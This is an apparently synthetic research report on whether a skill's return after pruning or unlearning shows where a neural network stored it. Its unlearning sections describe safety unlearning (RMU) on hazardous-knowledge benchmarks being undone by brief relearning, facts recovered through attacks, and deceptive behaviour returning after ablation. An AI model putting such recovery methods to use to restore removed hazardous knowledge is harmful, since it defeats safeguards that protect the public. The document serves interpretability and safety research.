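# Relearning after removal as a test of whether a skill was localized

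## What the return of a removed skill could mean

Relearning after removal is a way to check claims about where a neural network keeps a skill, meaning an ability or body of knowledge that shows up as performance on a stated test, such as recognizing place names or recalling a set of facts. A researcher disables part of a trained network, sees a skill disappear, and concludes that the skill was located in that part. If the skill comes back after a little more training, it is not obvious how that affects the conclusion.

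In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two of the sixteen blocks in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta that passes text through its blocks one after another. They tested function calling, in which the model reads a request and a list of software tools, then writes out the right tool's name and arguments. The intact model got 54% of the test items right, and after the deletion the score fell to zero. They then trained the remaining model on a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which took a few hundred update steps. Its score recovered to 88% of the original, even though the two blocks were still missing. In OLMo-2-1B, a model of about the same size, function calling was at 4% of its original score after the deletion and 97% after the training.

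Dhoka and colleagues chose those two blocks because their output looked most like their input, which suggested that the blocks mattered least. Nobody had claimed that function calling was localized there. But the numbers before and after the removal look just like those that other researchers offer as proof that a skill is localized.

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.2 billion of them. A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a single number, its activation. A region is any chosen subset of the weights, neurons or layers. Pruning a region means setting its weights to zero. Each block in a model like Llama adds its result to a running signal, so setting all of a block's weights to zero has the same effect as deleting the block, because it then adds nothing.

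Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a small and narrow dataset. Dhoka and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. At the rank they chose, sixteen, the correction to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million entries in the matrix itself. Relearning is any training after removal that brings the skill back, whether or not the training data teach it.

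### How fine-tuned skills came to be called localized

The phrase "skill localization" comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older model with roughly 100 million weights, on thirteen language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they then had two versions of every weight, one from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, and they asked how few of the fine-tuned values they could copy into the base model while keeping the skill. They called the copying grafting. In symbols,

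θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base,

where γ is a mask holding a one for every weight inside the region and a zero for every weight outside it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An optimization procedure searched for a small mask that kept the error on the task low.

The masks contained fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, but were enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4%, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 84.7%, compared with 88.0%. Masks this small did much worse when they were made from the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, so the size of a weight's change was not enough to identify the weights the search found.

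Grafting tests sufficiency, and it shows that these few thousand values are enough when added to the base model. The result depends heavily on the base model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set everything outside the region to zero instead of to its base value, even regions covering 90% of the weights failed without retraining. The grafted values therefore look more like an adjustment that uses existing abilities than a store of the whole skill. The experiment also does not rule out that a different few thousand weights would have worked as well.

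Whether a skill is localized can also depend on how the model was trained, so the same skill may be localized in one fine-tuned model but not in another. Single-task fine-tuning with AdamW, a common training algorithm, left no small region that accounted for the skill unless the researchers added a penalty on how far the weights moved. Models trained with AdamW on several tasks at once had such regions even without the penalty.

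### Three meanings of "necessary"

Testing whether a region is necessary requires removing it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) did this for coding in *Dissecting Language Models*. They scored each neuron by its average absolute activation on code divided by the same average on ordinary text, set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, recomputed the scores and repeated. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 80% while reducing it on general text by 20%. They hypothesized that this kind of pruning is more likely than other methods of control to remove a behaviour entirely rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models because of the cost, but they described retraining as an interesting test of how fundamental the removal was.

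Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied Qwen models specialized for mathematics or code. They ranked neurons by how much more strongly each one fired on the target task than on reading comprehension and dialogue. Removing about the top 10% wiped out the target skill, while performance on the other tasks held up fairly well. They took this to suggest that "critical task information is concentrated in a small portion of the network."

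That conclusion moves from one claim to another, and it is an easy move to miss. A necessity claim has the form "the model cannot have this skill without this region." It can mean at least three things:

- The fixed-weights claim: with every other weight left as it is, the model fails the test once the region is gone.
- The storage claim: the region holds all the stored information that the skill needs, and nothing outside it does. This is what "localized" means in the strict sense.
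- The no-substitute claim: no other region could take over the skill, whatever the further training.

Let r be the weights in the region, s all the other weights, and P(r, s) the score on the test. A pruning experiment shows that P(r, s) is high and P(0, s) is low, which establishes only the fixed-weights claim. Retraining then changes the other weights from s to s′, and if the skill returns, P(0, s′) is high.

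That result doesn't contradict the earlier one. P(0, s) is still low, so the fixed-weights claim holds however successful the retraining is. The objection that the region "was never necessary, because the skill came back" addresses a different claim. If the region really stayed at zero during retraining, the no-substitute claim is false, because s′ is a working substitute. Whether the storage claim holds depends on how the other weights got from s to s′. They may have held a copy of the skill from the start, or they may have learned it during retraining. Pruning results such as those of Siam and colleagues are useful support for the fixed-weights claim, but the claim that information is concentrated in a region is a storage claim.

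### Removal by unlearning

Much of the evidence about returning skills comes from unlearning, a different kind of removal that deletes no weights. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. It uses a forget set, the data the model should forget, and a retain set, on which its performance should hold. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, describe the usual goal as a model that behaves as if it had gone through the same fine-tuning without the forget set.

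Most methods build on gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards, so each step makes the forget-set text less likely under the model. The procedure has no built-in stopping point. When Luong and Chen varied only the learning rate, the same method could go from forgetting too little to making the forget set look less familiar than text the model had never seen. Gradient ascent acts on output probabilities and doesn't check what is left in the weights.

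Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations on retain-set text stay near their original values. RMU scrambles activations within a limited window of layers, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). The knowledge it targets may not be stored in those layers.

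Two tests recur in this literature. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 invented author profiles with twenty question-and-answer pairs each, and some of the profiles serve as the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Because the authors are invented, a model can't know about them until it is trained on their profiles. This makes it easy to produce a never-taught control, a comparable model that never learned the skill and gets the same retraining. Such a control is much harder to produce for hazardous biology, because pieces of that knowledge appear throughout the training text.

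### Four explanations of a return

There are four broad explanations for why a skill returns after it disappears, and more than one can be true at once.

One possibility is that the knowledge never left the region. It was hidden, meaning it was still in the weights but didn't reach the output, and retraining restored its path to the output. (Knowledge that is no longer in the weights is erased.) In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), facts that models had unlearned came back under attacks that supplied no new knowledge. In most of the models tested, they came back more readily under questions that went through a chain of related facts than under direct questions. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes that relearning a few entities reopens a pathway that many facts share, so other facts come back too. Both papers give good evidence that the knowledge was hidden somewhere in the model,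 but they don't establish which region held it.

Alternatively, a copy of the skill may have existed outside the removed region all along. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned in small steps partly because a "backup" part of a network often takes over when another part is removed. A skill can disappear even if a copy survives, because each block depends on the signal from earlier blocks, and a later block can stop contributing when its input no longer looks the way it did in training. Consistent with this, Dhoka and colleagues partly restored function calling by repairing the signal with a linear patch, which involves no training. Some of the machinery for the skill had probably survived in the remaining blocks, though the patch did clearly less well than retraining across the six abilities they tracked.

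A third possibility is that the model rebuilt the skill from related knowledge. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that chess models trained on many games, but not on how to answer a check, learned that skill from a small fraction of the data that a fresh model needed. These models had no earlier skill to recover, but they had already learned how the pieces move. A pruned skill could return equally quickly for the same reason.

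Last, the retraining data may simply have taught the skill anew. This explanation could apply to the opening example. The million tokens that Dhoka and colleagues used included function-calling exercises with answers written by the intact model, and the researchers had filtered out answers that did not show the skill. They also note that their data closely resemble the tests. When a model regains function calling after training on worked examples of it, the recovery is weak evidence about where the ability used to be.

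The explanations differ in what they imply about the region:

| Explanation of the return | Possible with the region held at zero? | Was the skill localized in the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hidden inside the region | No | Possibly |
| Copy outside the region | Yes | No |
| Rebuilt from related knowledge | Yes | Possibly |
| Taught anew by the retraining data | Yes | Possibly |

Only a copy outside the region contradicts the storage claim, and the bare fact of a return does not single it out. Speed is no help on its own, since rebuilding and teaching can both be fast. What helps more is savings: how much less training a model needs to regain a skill than a never-taught control needs to learn it. If a pruned model gets the skill back from 100,000 tokens and the control needs a million, the savings are 900,000 tokens, or 90%, and something specific to the skill probably outlived the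 pruning. If both need about the same, there is no reason to think that anything did. Dhoka and colleagues had no such control, as their question was how to repair small models cheaply, so their 88% fits a surviving copy, rebuilding and fresh teaching alike. (The tests that separate the four explanations get fuller treatment near the end of the report.)

### Why zeroing a region is the stronger test

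A removed skill can return in full even if it was perfectly localized. For example, all of a model's knowledge of some hazardous biology might sit in three layers. Applying RMU to exactly those layers would shift the weights modestly, and the model would then answer biology questions with noise and score no better than guessing. A short bout of fine-tuning could undo the shift and restore the score. The original claim about where the knowledge was stored would still be true, because the knowledge would have stayed in those layers the whole time.

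So a skill's return after unlearning is mostly evidence about the removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, after a modest amount of relearning, versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP, and those unlearned with a variant, Adaptive RMU, regained about 30. These results are bad for anyone relying on RMU to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, but they provide almost no evidence about which layers hold that knowledge.

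Zeroing the region takes the first row of the table away. Whatever the region held is gone, so a returning skill has to come from other weights or from the new data. If it returns quickly, from data that do not teach it, and well ahead of a never-taught control, the storage claim is in real trouble. A slow return from data full of worked examples does it no harm. This is why the missing experiment in Siam and colleagues matters. They did retrain pruned models, and saw accuracy recover substantially, but they report this for models that had lost the *least* task-specific neurons. What retraining would do after the loss of the crucial 10% is the thing one would want to know. (In an earlier study of smaller models, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the neurons most tied to a concept and saw performance recover within a few epochs.)

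Zeroing has its own weakness because it also damages abilities other than the skill being tested. After the cut, Llama-3.2-1B produced a readable function call for only 6% of the prompts, so much of what it lost was the ability to write in the required format. The collapse that Siam and colleagues saw often took the form of loops and meaningless text. The same models still gave fairly normal answers on reading comprehension and dialogue, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. But when a cut damages the signal that every later layer depends on, the drop in score overstates how much of the skill the region held, and part of the "relearning" is repair of that signal.

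A skill that fails to return needs the same care. In the TRIAGE experiments, some unlearned models regained very little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Testing only the forgotten material would have made them look resistant to relearning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on simple arithmetic from 58% to 13%, and that nearly 100 billion tokens of further training, followed by fine-tuning, did not restore it. That is about 100,000 times the training that revived function calling in the smaller model. The lost layers may have had no substitute, or the model may have had too few layers left to do the calculation, wherever the knowledge had been. The result can't show that no substitute exists, because that claim covers every possible course of retraining and only one was tried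 here.

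## Early neural networks in which relearning some memories restored others

As early as the 1980s, researchers were damaging and retraining neural networks to learn how they store memories. A typical experimental network then had one or two thousand weights. Retraining a damaged network on some of what it had forgotten also improved its memory of things left out of the retraining. The networks were simple enough that later authors could calculate how large this effect should be, and the same mathematics extends to a pruned region.

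### Items left out of the retraining

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986). A Boltzmann machine is a network of on-off units that switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Theirs learned to link 20 three-letter words to their meanings. After damaging it, they retrained it on 18 of the words, and its performance on the other two also improved.

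Later accounts disagree about what the damage was. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, says noise was added to the weights, while *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal modern re-implementation, says weights were set to zero. These two kinds of damage can have opposite effects on relearning, as the mathematics below shows.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) used a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units (units between input and output) and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten binary digits to another. After 1,300 passes through the list, the network had learned them all. They then trained it on five new associations for 400 passes, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on only part of the original list.

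When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 of the old associations, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same was true of the other 90 when they retrained it on only 10. The strings were random, so learning one pair could not teach the network a rule for the others. Hinton and Plaut attributed the result to each association being stored across many weights that it shares with other associations. Retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which helps the rest.

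Unusually, every connection in their network had two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero, and the network used their sum. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the recent damage without destroying the new associations. But the authors note that their analysis works equally well with ordinary weights.

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether the retraining data had to come from the original list. They trained a network of the same size on 100 random pairs, damaged it, and then trained it on five pairs it had never seen. They damaged the network either by training it on five other new pairs or by adding a random vector to the weights, and made 380 runs of each version.

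After one pass through the new pairs, memory of the original list had improved in 241 runs (63.4%) of the first version and 248 runs (65.3%) of the second. The share fell below half after the fifth pass in the first version but stayed above half for all fifty passes in the second. These majorities are modest, and the authors counted improvements but did not report their size. The first version's 380 runs also all came from one trained network and twenty small sets of pairs, so they amount to far fewer than 380 independent tests. Still, the experiment shows that a forgotten memory can improve during training on unrelated data.

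### The size of the effect in a linear network

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) worked out the mathematics for a network with n weights and one output. The output is w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. An association pairs an input vector x with a target d, and it is stored in the network when w·x = d.

Let w* be a set of weights that satisfies every association. Damage moves the weights to w* + v, where v is a random displacement. The output for an input x is then wrong by v·x. If the components of x are random, with mean zero and variance one, the squared error (v·x)² averages |v|², the squared length of v.

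The network is then retrained on n₂ of the associations by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a single association, that direction is a multiple of its input vector x. So however long the retraining lasts, the total change in the weights is always a sum of multiples of the n₂ input vectors. Training stops when the error on these associations reaches zero, and the remaining displacement is then at right angles to all n₂ input vectors.

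Retraining has therefore removed exactly the part of v that lay in the span. If P is the operation that picks out this part, the displacement has gone from v to v − Pv. The span has n₂ dimensions out of n, and a randomly oriented span contains, on average, a fraction n₂/n of the squared length of v. Therefore

average error on an untouched association after relearning = (1 − n₂/n) × its average error before.

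In a network with n = 100 weights, relearning n₂ = 40 associations reduces the error on the others by 40%, from 1.00 to 0.60 if v has length one.

This agrees with Stone and Jupp's theorem. They give the expected improvement per untouched association as (n₂/n²) × E|x|² × E|v|², where E is the average. An input vector with n components of variance one has an average squared length of n, so the expression reduces to (n₂/n) × E|v|², or n₂/n of the initial error. They also ran 1,000 simulations of a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 associations and testing another 50. The error started at about one, and the mean improvement was about 0.5, as predicted.

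The theorem describes the average result, and in a single run relearning can make the untouched associations worse. With only two weights, relearning one association improves the other about 68% of the time. Stone and Jupp proved that the probability of improvement is always above one half, and that it approaches one as the network grows if the relearned and untouched sets each remain a fixed proportion of n.

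### Why unrelated training can help

Harvey and Stone's result needs a different argument, because the new pairs contain no information about w*. They give a geometric one, in which each possible setting of the weights is a point in n-dimensional space and the damaged point w* + v lies on a sphere centred on w*. They assume that training on the new task moves the weights in a straight line towards a solution outside the sphere. If the line first passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights get closer to w* for a while, and the old memories improve.

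The line from the damaged point to the new solution misses the inside of the sphere only when the damaged point lies on the cap facing the new solution. In two dimensions this cap is less than half of the circle. In many dimensions it is a tiny part of the surface, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies nearly at right angles to any given direction. So after almost any random damage, moving the weights towards the new solution at first also moves them closer to the old one.

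The same picture gives the size of the benefit. Let u be the displacement from w* to the new solution. After the weights have covered a fraction t of the way, their displacement from w* is (1 − t)v + tu. Two random directions in a large space are almost at right angles, so its squared length is close to

(1 − t)²|v|² + t²|u|².

For small t the first term shrinks faster than the second grows, so the distance falls. The largest possible reduction, as a share of |v|², is |v|²/(|v|² + |u|²). This is one half if the new solution is as far from w* as the damaged point was, but about 1% if it is ten times as far. If training continues to the end, the displacement is u, which is larger than the damage it replaced.

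That would explain a benefit that comes early and then disappears, but the measured effect was weaker than the geometry predicts. Harvey and Stone attributed this to their assumptions, since real training doesn't follow a straight line and damage from learning another task isn't random in direction. Stone and Jupp later proved that, in their linear network, learning new random associations can't be expected to help more than relearning the same number of old ones.

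### Pruned weights that may move and pruned weights that may not

The damage in these experiments could be undone because every weight was free to move back. After pruning, the zeroed weights can move back only if the experimenter lets them train again instead of freezing them at zero. The following comparison is the author's calculation, not a published result. It uses the linear network above, with normally distributed inputs that don't depend on w*.

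If 20 of the 100 weights are set to zero, the displacement v is minus the old values of those 20 weights, and zero in the other 80 positions. In the first case, all 100 weights can change during relearning. The earlier derivation still applies, because the inputs are random relative to v even though v is not random. Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, proved a version of the theorem that covers this case. Relearning 40 associations therefore reduces the error on those not relearned by 40%, as before. On average, each zeroed weight returns to 40% of its old value.

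If the 20 weights are now held at zero, each association loses what those weights contributed to its output, and the other 80 weights must compensate. They can do this perfectly for the 40 relearned associations, since there are more weights than associations to fit. But the missing contribution depends on the inputs to the 20 frozen weights, which are unrelated to the inputs to the other 80. The changes that repair the 40 associations therefore contain no information about what the other associations are missing. Those associations keep their old errors, and the changes add new ones.

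A standard result on random matrices gives the size of the addition. If m weights are free to move, relearning n₂ associations multiplies the error on an untouched one by an average of

1 + n₂/(m − n₂ − 1).

With m = 80 and n₂ = 40, this is 1 + 40/39, or about 2.03, so the error roughly doubles. The table shows the average error on an untouched association as a multiple of its error just after pruning.

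| Associations relearned | All 100 weights free | 20 pruned weights held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.03 |
| 70 | 0.30 | 8.78 |

In both columns, the network perfectly relearns the associations it trains on. A researcher who tested only those associations would miss the difference between the columns.

These numbers affect how to interpret both outcomes of a pruning test. If the region is free to change and the untouched items improve, the region may have filled up again, so the improvement is no evidence that the other weights held a copy. If the region is frozen and the untouched items fail to improve, that is poor evidence that the skill was localized there. In this network, the untouched items got worse even though every association was spread over all 100 weights rather than stored in the 20.

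*Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) adds an important qualification to the free-region result. It studied a network that forgets because all its weights shrink by the same proportion, and it assumed arbitrary targets, so the weights served only to memorize them. Relearning some associations then made the others worse. In simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 associations roughly doubled the error on the other 50. When every weight shrinks, each output loses the same fraction of its target, and one arbitrary target contains no information about another.

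Zeroing a region is partly this kind of damage. If the region accounts for 20% of the squared length of w*, then 20% of the squared length of the displacement points towards zero, and the rest is at right angles and acts like random noise. The author estimates that, in a network that has memorized 80 arbitrary associations starting from weights of zero, relearning 40 of them reduces the error on the others by about a third instead of 40%. The benefit could disappear in a network that had memorized only a few associations.

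Improvement on untouched items is good evidence of surviving memory only when a never-taught network doesn't improve in the same way. If the targets follow a rule, so that one fixed w* generates all of them, a never-taught network that learns 40 of the associations also reduces its error on the others by 40%, through ordinary generalization. The pruned network starts with much less error, but its percentage improvement is the same. If the targets are arbitrary, the never-taught network gets worse on the others, while a network damaged by random noise improves by 40%.

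Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, made a similar distinction between recovery, which depends on the original learning, and generalization, which does not. They found recovery without any generalization in networks with hidden units. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their old values.

### Where random inputs stop being a guide

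For a modern model with a billion weights, the linear formula predicts that relearning a thousand random associations would reduce the error on the rest by only one part in a million. When a large language model regains much of a skill after brief retraining, the explanation must therefore involve something that random inputs lack, most likely shared structure.

Even the experiment of Hinton and Plaut had some. Their inputs were zeros and ones, so any two of them overlapped, and damage along the direction they had in common harmed every association at once. A few associations are enough to repair damage of that kind. For a simple network with such inputs, they calculated that retraining on 50 of 100 associations should at first improve an untouched one 94% as much as a retrained one. With inputs that average zero, the benefit that one association gets from another shrinks as the network grows.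 (A shift common to all the old memories is also how Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain a kind of forgetting that reverses itself.)

Structure can also change the result for a frozen region. The re-implementation of the 1986 experiment zeroed half the weights of a small network, kept them at zero, and retrained it on 18 of 20 words. Accuracy on the features of the two missing words rose from 80.5% to 82.5%, averaged over 30 runs. The effect was weak, since single runs ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. The words in this version had overlapping meanings. *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* reports that with independent random meanings there was no recovery, only further forgetting, as the linear calculation would predict.

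Plaut found a much larger difference within one network, which had learned to produce the meanings of 40 words from their spellings. In some trials he removed half of the connections that refined a rough first estimate of the meaning, and in others he removed 30% of the connections that processed the spelling. After either removal, the network still got about 20% of the words right. He then retrained it on half of the words.

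After the cut near the meanings, accuracy on the untrained words rose from 20% to 68%. After the cut near the spelling, it did not rise, and the network relearned even the trained words more slowly. Plaut attributed the difference to what the missing connections had done. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so practice on some of them helps with others. Spelling is almost unrelated to meaning (*cat* looks like *cot* but means something closer to *dog*), so the network has to learn the first step for each word separately.

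The linear model would have predicted no recovery in either case. It is reasonably accurate when the pruned region did something different for each item. It is unreliable when the region did much the same thing for all of them, because the remaining connections can then learn that function from a few examples and apply it to the rest. Much of what a language model does is probably shared across items in this way.

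## Concept neurons pruned from small language models

In early 2024, Lo and colleagues tried the prune-and-retrain test on three language models that were small even then: DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They set out to remove the concept of place names from each model. They concluded that a model can regain a pruned concept by moving it to other neurons, but their results support a narrower claim.

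They first fine-tuned each model for named-entity recognition, which means finding the names in a sentence and labelling each as a person, place, organization or something else. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, on the CoNLL-2003 training set, which has about 15,000 sentences with 7,140 labelled place names. The main measure was F1, which runs from zero to one and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the real names it finds.

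### Choosing and zeroing the neurons

To find the neurons for place names, Lo and colleagues ran each model on text in which every word had a concept label. They gave each neuron the score

|average activation on place names − average activation on other words|.

The score doesn't correct for how much a neuron's activation varies, so the ranking may favour neurons simply because their activations are large. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, while one that averages 10.0 and 9.0 scores 1.0, even if its activation normally varies by much more than 1.0.

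They then zeroed the weights of the top-ranked half of all the neurons. Judging by how the paper numbers them, the neurons in each of the two distilled models are the 768 outputs of the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, and the 768 outputs of each of the six blocks after it. That makes 5,376 neurons per model, about 2,700 of which were zeroed. Because this was half of the network, the experiment couldn't have located place names precisely, whatever the result.

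After the cut, they retrained the models on the same labelled sentences. The table shows average F1 across all types of name.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, top place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
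| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Pruning concept neurons from DistilBERT removed almost all of its performance, but the model regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run, its F1 on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941.

But the damage extended beyond place names. Removing the place-name neurons cut F1 on place names by about 95% and F1 on all names by about 96%. When Lo and colleagues removed the neurons that ranked highest for *person* names, overall F1 fell to 0.037, almost the same as after the place-name removal. Both removals nearly eliminated the ability to label names of any kind, so they are poor evidence that either set of neurons held one particular concept.

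The DistilGPT2 results count more strongly against the claim that the chosen neurons were special. Removing them lowered the model's F1 by 11%, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 51%. The randomly pruned model gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069), but took longer to recover because it had more to regain. Lo and colleagues took this slower recovery as a sign that rapid relearning is peculiar to concept neurons. The model pruned of concept neurons also climbed well past its original score, so the first three epochs had not fully trained it on the task, and some of the "recovery" was ordinary learning.

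Random pruning may have done more harm than targeted pruning because it removed more of the embedding layer, on which every later layer depends. At most 1% of DistilGPT2's top-ranked neurons were in that layer, so targeted pruning left it nearly intact, while random pruning would have removed about half of it. In DistilBERT, about 12% of the top-ranked neurons were in the embedding layer, or roughly 330 of its 768. DistilBERT's collapse might therefore have come more from damage to this layer than from the loss of place names. Randomly pruning DistilBERT would have helped to test this, but the random baseline covers only DistilGPT2.

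### What the retraining data taught

The retraining sentences had place-name labels, so two epochs gave the model about 14,000 examples of the skill it had lost, two-thirds as many as in the original fine-tuning. This data could easily have taught the skill from scratch, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

Lo and colleagues did not run a never-taught control, which would have helped. One could take a DistilBERT never trained on these labels, zero the same neurons and train it for the same two epochs. If it also reached 0.915, there would be no sign that anything from the earlier fine-tuning had survived the pruning. But this control would test only the labelling skill, because an ordinary pretrained DistilBERT already encodes a good deal of information about places from its general training text.

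In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeatedly removed the concept of deception from DistilGPT2. He located it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a large set of features. After every round of removal, adversarial training brought the deceptive behaviour back, and the model's general command of language got slightly worse each time. He similarly took this as evidence against localization, but the model may have learned the behaviour again from the adversarial training.

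### Where the concept went

Saliency was one of two measures Lo and colleagues used to follow the concept. They ranked the neurons by their response to place names, split the list into groups of 100, and gave every neuron in a group the same score, from one for the top group towards zero for the bottom group. In DistilBERT, the last block's share of the salient neurons (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 22% to 9% after pruning and retraining, while the fourth block's share rose from 14% to 20%. Lo and colleagues concluded from shifts like these that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

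Saliency is a rank, so about half of the neurons in any model will count as salient, even if the model can't recognize a single place. It can show which neurons respond most, but not whether they respond strongly enough to be useful.

For DistilGPT2, the "before" and "after" columns in the published figures also appear to be reversed. The last block is listed as having 26% of the salient neurons before pruning and 8% after retraining. But in the random-pruning results, which started from the same kind of fine-tuned model, it had only 7% at the start. The neuron totals also suggest a reversal. The "before" percentages correspond to whole numbers of neurons out of 1,300 and the "after" percentages to whole numbers out of 2,700, but the smaller total should belong to the pruned model, which had half as many neurons left to rank.

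With the columns exchanged, the salient neurons in DistilGPT2 shifted *towards* the last block, from 8% to 26%. Random pruning produced almost the same shift, from 7% to 28%, so the shift probably has little to do with place names. In GPT-2, the last block also gained the most, rising from under 1% to 11%, although the four blocks before it lost ground. Of the three models, only DistilBERT clearly fits the account that salient neurons move to earlier layers.

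The other measure, similarity, compares what a neuron responded to before pruning and after retraining. Lo and colleagues took the five words most strongly associated with the neuron's activation at each stage, converted them to word vectors, averaged each set of five, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine is one when the averages point in the same direction, and the researchers treated any value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

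One neuron in DistilBERT's fifth block had "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian" among its top words at first, and "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus" after two epochs. By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" was back among them, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The researchers suggested that such neurons were "primed" to take on the pruned concept because they had already represented a similar one.

They were cautious about this link, and some of their own results are evidence against it. In the experiment on person names, average similarity after eight epochs fell steadily through the network, from 0.93 in the embedding layer to 0.04 in the last block. But the last block also had the highest average saliency for person names, so the relearned concept was strongest in the layer where a typical neuron now responded to quite different words than before.

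### Whether the zeroed neurons could grow back

Whether pruned weights can change during retraining matters a great deal, as the frozen-region calculation for linear networks showed. Lo and colleagues don't say whether theirs could. In their summary, they describe tracking concepts "in pruned neurons during retraining", which would make little sense if those neurons stayed inactive. But they count salient neurons only among the "non-pruned" ones, and one of their diagrams of a retrained model marks the pruned neurons as inactive.

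After the removal and retraining for person names, average saliency in the last four blocks was between 0.76 and 0.87. If the zeroed neurons remained inactive, they would fill the bottom half of the ranking and push every surviving neuron into the top half, with an average of about 0.75. The reported scores look similar, so the zeroed neurons probably did remain inactive, and part of the reported rise in saliency was probably an automatic result of the ranking.

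If the zeroed neurons were held at zero during retraining, the surviving half of DistilBERT was able to take over the skill, and the claim that the removed half had no substitute is false. If the zeroed neurons were free to change, neither conclusion follows, because they may have relearned the skill themselves. Either way, the result doesn't refute the claim that the skill was stored in the removed neurons, since the labels could have taught it to whichever neurons were available.

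A neuron set to zero sometimes stays there during training even if nothing is done to keep it there. Suppose a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v contributes v·φ(w·x) for an input x, where φ is a function with φ(0) = 0. Training changes v in proportion to φ(w·x) and changes w in proportion to v. If both sets of weights are zero, both changes are zero, so ordinary training can't revive the neuron. If only w is zero, the neuron can grow back, because v still passes a training signal to it. If a paper reports only that it "set the weights to zero", readers can't tell whether the neuron could have grown back, which they need to know to interpret the result.

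*Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that an attack could revive concepts pruned from image generators, and that the positions of the zeroed weights leaked information about those concepts.

### Pruning one skill while sparing others

In their coding experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots avoid one weakness of the place-name study by measuring what else the pruning damages. They also zeroed the incoming weights, incoming bias and outgoing weights of each pruned feed-forward neuron, so by the argument above those neurons would have stayed at zero during ordinary retraining.

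How much removing a skill damages a model's other abilities depends on which abilities must be kept. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping other programming languages than to remove code while keeping general text. Removing one class from an image classifier was much easier. Accuracy on pictures of rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

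The results also depended on the type of model. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons opened a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the loss on code and the loss on general text, compared with 28.4 for attention neurons, which help carry information between words. In Pythia-1.4B, the two figures were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Unlike Pythia, OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialized, though the two models differ in other ways too.

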